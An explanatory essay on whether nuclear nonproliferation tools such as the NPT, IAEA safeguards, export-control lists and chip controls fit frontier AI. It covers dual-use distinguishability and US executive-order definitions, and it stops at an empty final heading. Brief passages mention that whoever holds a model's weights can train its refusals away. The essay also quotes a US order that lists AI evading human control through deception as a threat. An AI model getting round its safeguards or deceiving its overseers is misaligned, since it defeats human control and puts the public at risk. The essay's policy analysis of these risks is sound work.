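# Nonproliferation concepts applied to frontier AI, and where they fail to fit

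## How nuclear nonproliferation works

Nuclear nonproliferation is policy meant to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states or groups. It took shape after 1945 and now combines a treaty, an inspectorate, several groups of exporting countries, and the alliances and sanctions that large powers use to influence smaller ones' decisions. Analysts and governments have recently borrowed parts of it for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Whether those parts fit AI depends on why they work for nuclear weapons, to the extent that they do. Much of the reason is that a bomb needs a material that is very hard to make.

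### Fissile material as the bottleneck

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, whose atoms split when they absorb a neutron and release more neutrons that split other atoms. In practice this means uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. A country can raise the share of uranium-235, a process called enrichment. At 20 percent the product counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and most of the world's HEU is above 90 percent. Alternatively, a country can irradiate uranium-238 in a reactor, which turns some of it into plutonium, and then chemically separate the plutonium from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing.

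Either route takes large, specialised plants. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research arm of the US Congress, judged in *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993) that making the material was the hardest stage of a weapons programme, harder than building the device or fitting it to a missile or aircraft. Engineering details remain secret, but the basic principles of bomb design have been public for decades. A competent designer could trust a simple fission bomb to work without a nuclear test.

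Building and running the plants also leaves more traces than testing the other components or assembling a few weapons, so the Office called the plants the principal chokepoints. A chokepoint usually means a necessary input that few suppliers can provide, so that withholding it blocks the end product. Secrecy is also expensive. By the Office's estimate, a full clandestine programme without foreign expertise could cost 10 to 50 times as much as a small one with outside help that aimed at one or two bombs. Iraq spent over 20 times the minimum before the 1991 Gulf War without producing a weapon.

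Stocks of HEU are small and concentrated in two countries. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, puts the world total at about 1,240 tonnes at the start of 2025, with Russia and the United States holding about 93 percent. Its appendix lists significant enrichment plants in only fourteen countries, and not all of those plants are running. Most of them make reactor fuel. But if its owners reconfigured it, a commercial plant could produce enough HEU for hundreds of weapons a year, so the regime has to monitor civilian industry as well as militaries.

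### The treaty and its inspectors

The legal core of the regime is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It sorts states by date. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Everyone else joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Of the eleven articles in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the text as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes it, these matter most here:

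- **Article II.** Non-nuclear-weapon states pledge not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them. Article I puts the matching duty on the weapon states, which may not hand weapons to anyone or help a non-weapon state to get them.
- **Article III.** Non-nuclear-weapon states accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. No party may export such material to them, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing it, unless the material comes under inspection.
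- **Article IV.** All parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to share equipment and knowledge for it, which was part of the bargain for giving up the bomb.
- **Article VI.** All parties, the weapon states included, undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. There is no deadline.

The UN counts 191 parties to the treaty, though North Korea's membership is disputed. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, but Article X allows any party to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

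The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a system of safeguards, which use inspection, measurement and record-keeping to verify that nobody diverts peaceful nuclear material to weapons. The agency designs them around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed to make a bomb. Safeguards can detect diversion and deter it through the risk of detection, but they cannot physically prevent it. A treaty member can legally stockpile material and then withdraw, and states outside the treaty have few obligations to the agency. In 1993 inspectors had few means of finding undeclared plants, which the Office of Technology Assessment considered a greater danger than diversion from declared ones. Iraq had just shown how large a hidden programme could grow in a state that was party to the treaty. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives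 inspectors wider access in the states that accept it.

### The supplier groups

Article III does not list the equipment it covers, so a group of exporting states, the Zangger Committee, began meeting in 1971 to draw up a list. It is known as the trigger list because exporting an item on it triggers the requirement for safeguards. This was an early control list, a published list that uses technical parameters to define which items need an export licence.

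India's nuclear explosion in 1974 persuaded the main exporters to go beyond the NPT's requirements. The next year they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to restrain sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group's 27 members extended the controls to a long list of dual-use goods (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), such as precision machine tools, high-strength alloys and carbon-fibre products. The Office of Technology Assessment said that export controls and safeguards together had made it very difficult to buy a complete plant for producing weapons material. Parts and obsolete technology were easier to get. Iraq, for example, had turned to calutrons, an electromagnetic method of enrichment from the 1940s.

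Other groups apply the same method to other weapons.

| Group | Began | What its lists cover |
|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee | 1971 | Nuclear material and equipment made specially for processing it |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | The same, plus nuclear-related dual-use goods |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Ingredients of chemical weapons, dangerous pathogens and toxins, and equipment for making them |
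| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, and their parts |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, including electronics, computers and software |

None of these is a treaty. Members agree on the lists by consensus, and each government enforces them through its own licensing law. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western countries withheld strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom's members had already struggled to maintain restraint. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said that allies that wanted the trade were constantly pressing to dilute the CoCom list. Wassenaar is looser than CoCom because no member can veto another's export.

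### The record

At a news conference in March 1963, President Kennedy warned that ten countries might have nuclear weapons by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In January 2026, nine countries had them: the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs in the 1980s and dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet weapons on their territory back to Russia.

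This result is remarkable compared with Kennedy's warning, but the warning may be a poor baseline. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed six decades of American intelligence estimates and expert forecasts and found them far too pessimistic overall, with independent experts more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. Early forecasters assumed that technical ability drove proliferation and paid too little attention to whether a government wanted a bomb. Forecasts could also be too optimistic. Five days before the first Soviet test, in August 1949, American intelligence still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Every country that built a bomb had been on the lists of suspects, so the forecasters were better at identifying candidates than at predicting how many would build one, or when.

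Past failures show where the barriers are weak. India got the plutonium for its 1974 test from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Pakistan got designs for the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates lighter uranium from heavier, from A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who took them home from his job with a Dutch contractor in the 1970s. Khan's network later sold the technology abroad. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces its spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The supplier groups were designed to restrain governments and their licensed exporters, but much of this trade went through private middlemen.

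North Korea has challenged nearly every part of the regime. It joined the NPT in 1985, refused a special inspection in 1993, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and carried out the first of its six nuclear tests to date in 2006. Kristensen and Korda's appendix reports independent estimates of its highly enriched uranium ranging from 330 to 1,860 kilograms. The wide range shows how much information outsiders lose when inspectors leave.

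The weapon states are also doing poorly on their side of the treaty. Kristensen and Korda report that all nine nuclear-armed states were strengthening their arsenals in 2025, and New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. In May 2026, the NPT's periodic review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, the third in a row to fail over a single regional issue, according to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026).

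### How much credit denial deserves

Safeguards and export controls work largely by denial, which means withholding an item, an input or knowledge to stop or slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Other tools reduce demand for the weapons. An ally under American protection has less need for its own bomb, and a government that expects sanctions has more to lose by seeking one. American nuclear specialists have disagreed since 1945 about whether denial or reducing demand matters more, as Jenkins observed in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*.

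The sharpest recent criticism of denying states nuclear technology came from R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT. After studying centrifuge development in twenty countries, Kemp concluded that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that can be controlled. MIT News summarised the finding as showing that present-day policies would not have stopped the past programmes. Secret centrifuge plants are also extremely hard to detect. If so, enrichment is already less of a bottleneck, and *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* suggests returning to institutions that address states' motives for seeking nuclear weapons.

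Those who stress alliances reach a similar conclusion on political grounds. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in The Jordan Times' *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?*, argued that the key question about future spread is what happens to American alliances and to extended deterrence, the promise to defend an ally with one's own nuclear weapons. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, credits treaties, security commitments and tough penalties together with limiting proliferation. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, was more sceptical, holding that American experts and officials share a "proliferation paradigm", a picture of nuclear history that keeps them from imagining much beyond more or less of the same policies. If that picture inflated the forecasts, the gap between forecast and outcome cannot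 measure what policy achieved.

The causes are hard to separate because they often operated in the same case. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States pressured both governments, and its leverage over Seoul came from their alliance. The sale fell through, which can be credited to denial or to alliance politics. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that technical restrictions can slow proliferation, but that the main long-term barriers are "institutional rather than technological". That seems about right on this evidence. Denial made bombs slower and more expensive to build and easier to detect, which mattered most where somebody used the time to change a government's mind. Kemp's findings weaken the case for relying on denial now, but they are consistent with denial having done more in the decades when fewer countries could build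 a centrifuge.

### How a frontier model is made and used

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer needs chips, data and algorithms. The chips are specialised processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The data are mostly text, along with images, computer code and other material. The algorithms are the methods for turning the data into a model using the chips.

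The model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. In training, the computer takes a passage, uses the current weights to predict the next fragment of a word (a "token"), measures how far off the prediction was, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, ratings of its replies, and tasks whose results a program can check. They do not write the model's abilities in by hand at any stage.

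Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the first and usually longest phase, a common approximation for models that use all their weights on every token is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of data takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need nearly 3,000 years to do this, and 16,000 such chips would need about 65 days, which is why developers train these models in data centres. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls as better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of compute yields.

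Using the finished model is far cheaper than making it. At one byte per weight, the model in the example above is a 400-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. A single server with eight high-end chips can run it for a few users at a time. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model or train it further for their own purposes. Serving millions of people at once still takes a great many chips.

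Developers release models in two main ways. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, and the developer cannot recall them. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers and users receive only the outputs of their requests, so the provider can keep records, refuse a request or close an account.

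## The argument for treating frontier AI as a proliferation problem

If a frontier model could help an amateur engineer a pathogen or break into a power grid, it would help anyone who got hold of it, including people who could never have trained it. Some analysts therefore see a proliferation problem, and want governments to keep the most dangerous models, and the means of making them, away from terrorists and hostile states. The nuclear nonproliferation regime is the obvious place to look for tools.

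Prominent people compared AI to nuclear technology early on. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recalled that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants. Gibbons (2026) wrote in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that by September 2026 the nuclear analogy appeared to have won out over at least fifty others. Much of this talk is loose, and it includes calls for a new Manhattan Project, which would be a race to build the technology, nearly the opposite of nonproliferation. The case for nonproliferation is narrower and therefore easier to test.

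### The three levers

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for treating frontier AI as a proliferation problem in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. Their strategy combines nonproliferation with strengthening a country's own AI industry and with deterrence by sabotage, in which rivals threaten to disable any project that aims at AI dominance.

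Deterrence works on states, which have territory and economies to lose. A terrorist group may have neither, so it is safer to keep dangerous capabilities from it. Even rivals share this interest, because an engineered pandemic would spread across borders. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT together despite having missiles aimed at each other.

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk in these terms. After Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, China's official account said that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and the American account announced a dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classed these steps as confidence-building measures rather than arms control because they come with no enforcement or verification.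 The nuclear precedent also took time. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw a benefit in stopping further spread. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until they have a similar understanding of what would make it stable.

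A group that wants a dangerous model can train one, get a copy of someone else's weights, or misuse a hosted model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a control for each route.

Compute security is meant to stop the group from training its own model. Governments would treat high-end AI chips much as they treat fissile material, by licensing exports, tracking where the chips go, and requiring chips to have features that help confirm their location. Hatz cites work by Sastry and colleagues, who argue that chips are easier to control than data and algorithms because hardware is tangible and comes from a concentrated supply chain.

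Information security protects the weights and the most sensitive research from thieves and spies. The precedent is the secrecy that states maintain around weapon designs, and it is discouraging. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and the philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, concluded that key ideas in AI would leak at a similar rate even under the security of Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. A model's weights, a file of several hundred gigabytes, are harder to smuggle out than an idea, but they are also far more valuable to a thief. Someone who steals them has the finished product, whereas someone who learns how a bomb works still needs fissile material to build one.

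The last lever is safeguards, meaning protections built into the model and the service around it rather than inspections, as the term means in the nuclear field. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that screen questions and answers, and check who their customers are. The nuclear precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without its code from arming a weapon. Such measures can work under hosted access, where the provider controls the whole system. They are much weaker against someone who holds the weights and can train the refusals away, so this lever depends on information security.

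### Six premises

Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor and control. For AI that is dangerous but easy to get, he suggests looking to the governance of genetic engineering instead. His conditions are a good start, but the levers assume more. The full argument for denial has six premises.

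1. **Regulators can tell peaceful use from harmful use at acceptable cost.** Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. An AI regulator would have to separate, for example, a defender's search for software flaws from an attacker's.
2. **A scarce physical input exists.** For a bomb this is fissile material. The candidate in AI is the advanced chip.
3. **The amount of that input needed stays roughly fixed.** Physics limits how little plutonium a bomb can contain, so the IAEA can design its inspections around a significant quantity. The equivalent in AI would be a level of training compute below which nobody could make a dangerous model.
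4. **Nobody can freely duplicate the controlled item.** A state that gives away a kilogram of plutonium no longer has it. Whoever copies a file of weights leaves the original in place.
5. **Regulators can describe dangerous items in advance.** Exporters know what an enrichment centrifuge looks like before a customer orders one. Some of a model's abilities are emergent, meaning that they appear in training without anyone having designed or reliably predicted them.
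6. **The main suppliers agree.** If one large supplier sells freely, the restraint of the others mostly costs them business.

The nuclear regime never fully met these conditions either. Commercial enrichment plants can be switched to making weapons material, A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from his workplace, and America's allies kept pressing to loosen the Cold War embargo. AI should therefore be judged by how much further it falls short, and by which controls that weakens. Compute security depends on a scarce input and a stable requirement for it. If the requirement shrinks slowly, controls on chips can still delay an adversary for some years. Information security has less room for error, since a single public leak of a model's weights permanently defeats it for that model.

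### The opposing case

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the researcher Lauren Kahn rejected the whole nonproliferation approach in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful across the economy, and that most of its military uses are not weapons, whereas the most important geopolitical use of splitting the atom is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. They accept that a model might teach an unskilled person to make a weapon of mass destruction, but in June 2025 they considered it uncertain whether that risk was real or hypothetical. They add that AI is only one of several things that make such weapons easier to acquire. Having more physics PhDs is another, and governments do not regulate advanced degrees like weapons.

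The comparison with PhDs is weak. A doctorate takes years and equips one person, who may well refuse to help a terrorist, while a single file of weights can serve any number of users. The point about breadth is stronger. Any restriction on a general-purpose technology also affects many harmless users, which makes controls more burdensome, though it does not show that AI is safe.

Horowitz and Kahn's central argument concerns excludability, the extent to which those who hold a resource can keep others from getting it. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel that lets some countries have nuclear material for energy and refuses it to others that want weapons. Such a cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere, and they see no such input in AI. They grant that chips come closest. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production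 of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, while Nvidia dominates design. But smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, and Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same hardware. Finished models are software, which companies want to sell as widely as they can.

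On this view, export controls can still delay proliferation, and their value depends on how governments use that time. But the delay may matter little. If open-weight models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, few of them will need large stocks of restricted chips, and the compliance of a few leading companies would not be enough to prevent proliferation.

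Part of this contrast rests on a misleading picture of nuclear technology. Horowitz and Kahn write that it depends on finite raw materials found in a few places, but many countries have uranium in the ground. The constraint is the industrial ability to enrich it, and by Kemp's account nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge. The nuclear chokepoint, like the one for chips, is therefore a manufacturing skill that others can learn, and the two are more alike than Horowitz and Kahn allow. Their point about copying still holds, because enriched uranium cannot be copied the way a trained model can.

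Finally, they argue that the strategic value of AI is continuous, while that of nuclear weapons is binary. Even a crude old bomb transforms a country's position, which is why Israel and the United States had just struck Iran's enrichment plants. An older AI model, like an older engine or aircraft carrier, is only as useful to a state as its performance allows. They concede that superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans, could have a binary effect if it gave its creator a lasting lead, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

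The two sides are partly discussing different adversaries. Advantage between states is relative, so a country gains something by keeping its rival a year behind, even if the rival has good AI. A terrorist needs a model that can do one particular job, and once such a model is freely available, further progress at the frontier makes no difference to that terrorist. The continuous value of AI therefore weakens the case for treating a rival's AI programme like a bomb programme, but it does little to answer the worry about rogue actors.

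The alternatives that Horowitz and Kahn prefer have the same gap. They would build on bodies and agreements that set standards for widely available technology, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Law of the Sea convention, and they think pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from more practical work. Common standards help companies and governments that mean to behave well, but they would do less to stop a group that has already downloaded a capable model and wants to misuse it. National regulation might constrain developers before they release a model, and LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks.

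### Whether the analogy needs a close fit

Hatz offers a different defence of the analogy. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, then followed up reference lists. She included works that focused mainly on AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, that made no recommendations, or that only proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as AI weapons. She sorted the remaining 43 works into four problem areas.

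| Problem area | Nuclear experience examined | A lesson drawn for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a transformative technology | Fission research and the first plans for international control | Rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead |
| International security and strategy | Arms races, deterrence and control of inputs | Closely matched competitors may be especially dangerous |
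| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA, arms control treaties and verification | Checking chips may be more feasible than checking software |
| Domestic safety regulation | Regulation of nuclear power, and liability law | Developers should have to show that risks stay below a set limit |

She found the work on domestic regulation quite optimistic. Analyses of an "IAEA for AI" were less favorable, and most stressed the idea's limits, including the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software that changes quickly.

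Hatz's central finding is that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. Some of its concepts carry over to AI. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combined the logic of nuclear arms races with that of patent races and found that investing in safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Nuclear history also offers warnings. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Hatz argues that equally ambitious ideas for AI get a hearing because serious people once proposed a plan like this.

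The review's selection rules would have excluded a critic who argued briefly, without working through a nuclear case, that the analogy fails, so the count of 43 doesn't measure how widely experts find the comparison useful. Her examples do show what people who study nuclear history closely have learned from it.

Hatz's argument only partly answers Horowitz and Kahn, who claim that nonproliferation is the wrong framework for AI policy. She does not dispute that copying a nuclear policy would require close similarity between the two technologies, but says that the uses she identifies for the analogy do not. She also counts discovering that a nuclear policy would fail for AI as one of the analogy's benefits, so her reply does not refute their claim. It does answer anyone who wants to drop the comparison altogether. It does less to address Horowitz and Kahn's other complaint, that the analogy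 inflates expectations of control. Considering bold proposals could inflate those expectations further if the proposals cannot work.

Advocates of compute security want governments to adopt actual controls, so their case needs more than a useful concept or a warning. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues borrow only the logic of controlling an input, and that they acknowledge two limits: chips emit no radiation to help inspectors find them, and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. This borrowing is more careful, but a policy based on it still works only if the input stays scarce and people can't get around the control by copying the product.

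## Dual use: can peaceful and harmful uses be told apart?

The case for denying dangerous AI to others depends on regulators being able to tell peaceful use from harmful use without excessive burden. That is hard for any dual-use technology, and the term "dual use" covers three different problems.

An item is dual-use when both civilians and armed forces buy it. The Wassenaar Arrangement's lists cover many such goods, including sensors, lasers and avionics. An export official can often decide a case by identifying the buyer.

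A process is dual-use when its owner can switch it between peaceful and harmful uses. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A single check is not enough because the owner may switch later, so somebody has to keep monitoring what the equipment makes.

Knowledge is dual-use when it serves both peaceful and harmful ends. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, give the example of an AI system that helps scientists synthesise new drugs and could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins. In such cases there may be nothing to monitor until someone acts on the knowledge.

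A frontier model fits all three descriptions. Companies sell it, further training can cheaply adapt it to new tasks, and people can learn from its answers. A control suited to one of these aspects can miss the others. For example, screening the customers who buy a model does not reveal what they will later train it to do.

### Enrichment levels as dividing lines

Nuclear regulators have an advantage here because they can measure the share of uranium-235 in a sample. The table lists the usual dividing lines and how much of the work of enriching natural uranium to 90 percent uranium-235 is complete at each. The work figures assume a plant that leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste.

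| Uranium-235 | Typical use | Work complete |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent | Natural uranium | None |
| 3 to 5 percent | Fuel for most power reactors | About two-thirds (at 4 percent) |
| 20 percent | Boundary between low and high enrichment | About nine-tenths |
| 90 percent | Weapons, and some submarine reactors | All |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early because enrichment means removing uranium-238. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Reaching the 4 percent used in ordinary reactor fuel requires removing about 825 uranium-238 atoms, and going from there to the 90 percent used in bombs requires removing fewer than 170 more. A country with a large stock of reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb.

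The 20 percent enrichment line is a convention, not a physical threshold, and was chosen because a bomb made from less enriched uranium would be impractically large. Some uses above the line are peaceful or permitted. Certain research reactors burn highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA's standard agreement lets a state take material out of inspection while the material fuels a submarine. Plutonium has no comparable scale. The IAEA treats almost all of it as usable in a weapon, yet France separates it commercially to make reactor fuel.

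Klyman and Piliero go too far when they say that nuclear technology has "hard lines" and that reprocessing and enrichment to bomb grade have no peaceful purpose. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe class peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, since the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. They quote a 1963 American intelligence estimate that found the early stages of the plutonium route "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a uranium sample is easy to classify even when the plant's purpose is hard to judge from outside. The lines between enrichment levels are useful mainly because states let inspectors in to take samples.

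### Why states accept some inspections and refuse others

Vaynman and Volpe's theory is about when states will open their doors in this way. It rests on two properties of a technology.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It is high when the military and civilian versions look different, come from separate production lines, appear in different places and take a long time to convert from one to the other. When distinguishability is low, a treaty needs more monitoring to catch cheating.

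*Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It tends to be high when the technology is cheap and has many applications. High integration makes monitoring more dangerous for the inspected state, because an inspector checking one thing will learn about many others.

Together these properties give four cases.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range rockets after 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
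| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". States there need intrusive inspection to trust each other, but allowing it would be too risky.

They tested the theory on 24 weapon technologies, some of which changed category over time. Rockets, for example, became easier to control. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stayed above ground. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

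By contrast, three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the late 1970s both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the banned list, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove that it was harmless.

Nuclear technology falls outside the dead zone because it has few uses, so inspecting a reactor reveals little about military equipment such as tanks. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they did not raise concerns about exposing the rest of their armed forces.

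The evidence for the dead zone is thinner than for the theory as a whole. Vaynman and Volpe scored the cases themselves, and only five fall in the dead zone. For one of these, motor vehicles, they record no attempt at an agreement. Another, biotechnology since 1953, produced the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no means of verification. Agreements in the dead zone are possible but very hard to verify.

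### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because they expect any sign of military purpose to be hidden in a system's code, where an inspector could find it only by seeing secrets important to the whole economy and the armed forces. In a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), they conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would fail for this reason when applied to the most general models. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further and calls civilian and military AI research "completely inseparable".

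AI was not among the 24 technologies, and their selection rules would probably have excluded it. They left out components and technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and stealth, and they describe AI as an enabling technology of this kind. Most of the excluded technologies would have fallen in the dead zone, they say, but states had little to gain from limiting them. That history may be a poor guide if governments come to fear advanced AI in a way they never feared microprocessors.

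The high score for integration seems correct. Distinguishability varies across the stages of making a model. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) rates it very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power, and high for the military hardware that a model might control. It also varies within a stage. The general text used in the first phase of training reveals almost nothing about the model's purpose, but a small set of satellite images of missile launchers, used for further training, reveals a good deal.

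Large computing clusters are the most promising place to look. Daley notes that they are big, fixed and power-intensive, like missile silos, but that, as in biotechnology, the same facility may serve commercial products, permitted research and intelligence work. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. An inspector could check the size without knowing the purpose. The agreement would avoid the dual-use problem by covering peaceful and military runs alike, much as the IAEA inspects all the nuclear material in a peaceful programme. But *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) observes that in both nuclear arms control and AI, monitors must still catch misuse that happens late, after the equipment has passed as legitimate.

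Vaynman and Volpe also think that policy could move military AI out of the dead zone. The leading states and companies could agree to make military systems recognisable by giving them digital watermarks, separate hardware or isolated networks. Vaynman and Volpe cite rockets as a precedent, but it is only partly encouraging, because each superpower had its own reasons to build silos for missiles and bigger boosters for space. A watermark on a military model has no such use to its owner, and a government that wanted to cheat could run an unmarked one.

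Even a perfect marker of civilian or military use would only partly separate harmful uses from peaceful ones, because a criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital is a civilian, while a military team that uses it to repair the hospital's software is doing no harm. Klyman and Piliero's claim that the civil-military distinction has no analogue in AI is mostly right for the models themselves, but even a clear distinction would be the wrong one for identifying misuse by small groups.

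### An American definition and its successor

The US government tried to write the idea into policy in October 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed by President Biden and printed in the Federal Register, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that meets all of these conditions:

- Its training uses broad data and generally self-supervision, which means learning from the data without human labels.
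- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the order's word for weights.
- It applies across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception.

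The order used "dual use" in an unusual sense. Its definition did not depend on who used the model or why, and one of the capabilities it covered, evading human control, is not normally a use that a customer chooses. The definition also included models whose developers had added safeguards, which makes sense if others might remove them. It could identify models that deserved attention without distinguishing good uses from bad ones. The term was also easy to apply too broadly. In a report, NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, used "foundation model" as a synonym for the order's term, while acknowledging that not all foundation models have dual-use capabilities.

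President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. In June 2026 he signed Order 14409, which created a category of "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies are to judge models by their cyber capabilities, defensive as well as offensive, and likens this to the treatment of dual-use goods under Wassenaar. The National Security Agency judges the models with a classified benchmark, and, according to Breaking Defense (2026), developers may never learn the result. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that a company can decline to hand over its model but cannot see or contest the test used to classify it as covered.

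The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models it covers as unknown. Secrecy may stop developers from training a model to pass the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government's criteria are sensible.

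### The same flaw for defender and attacker

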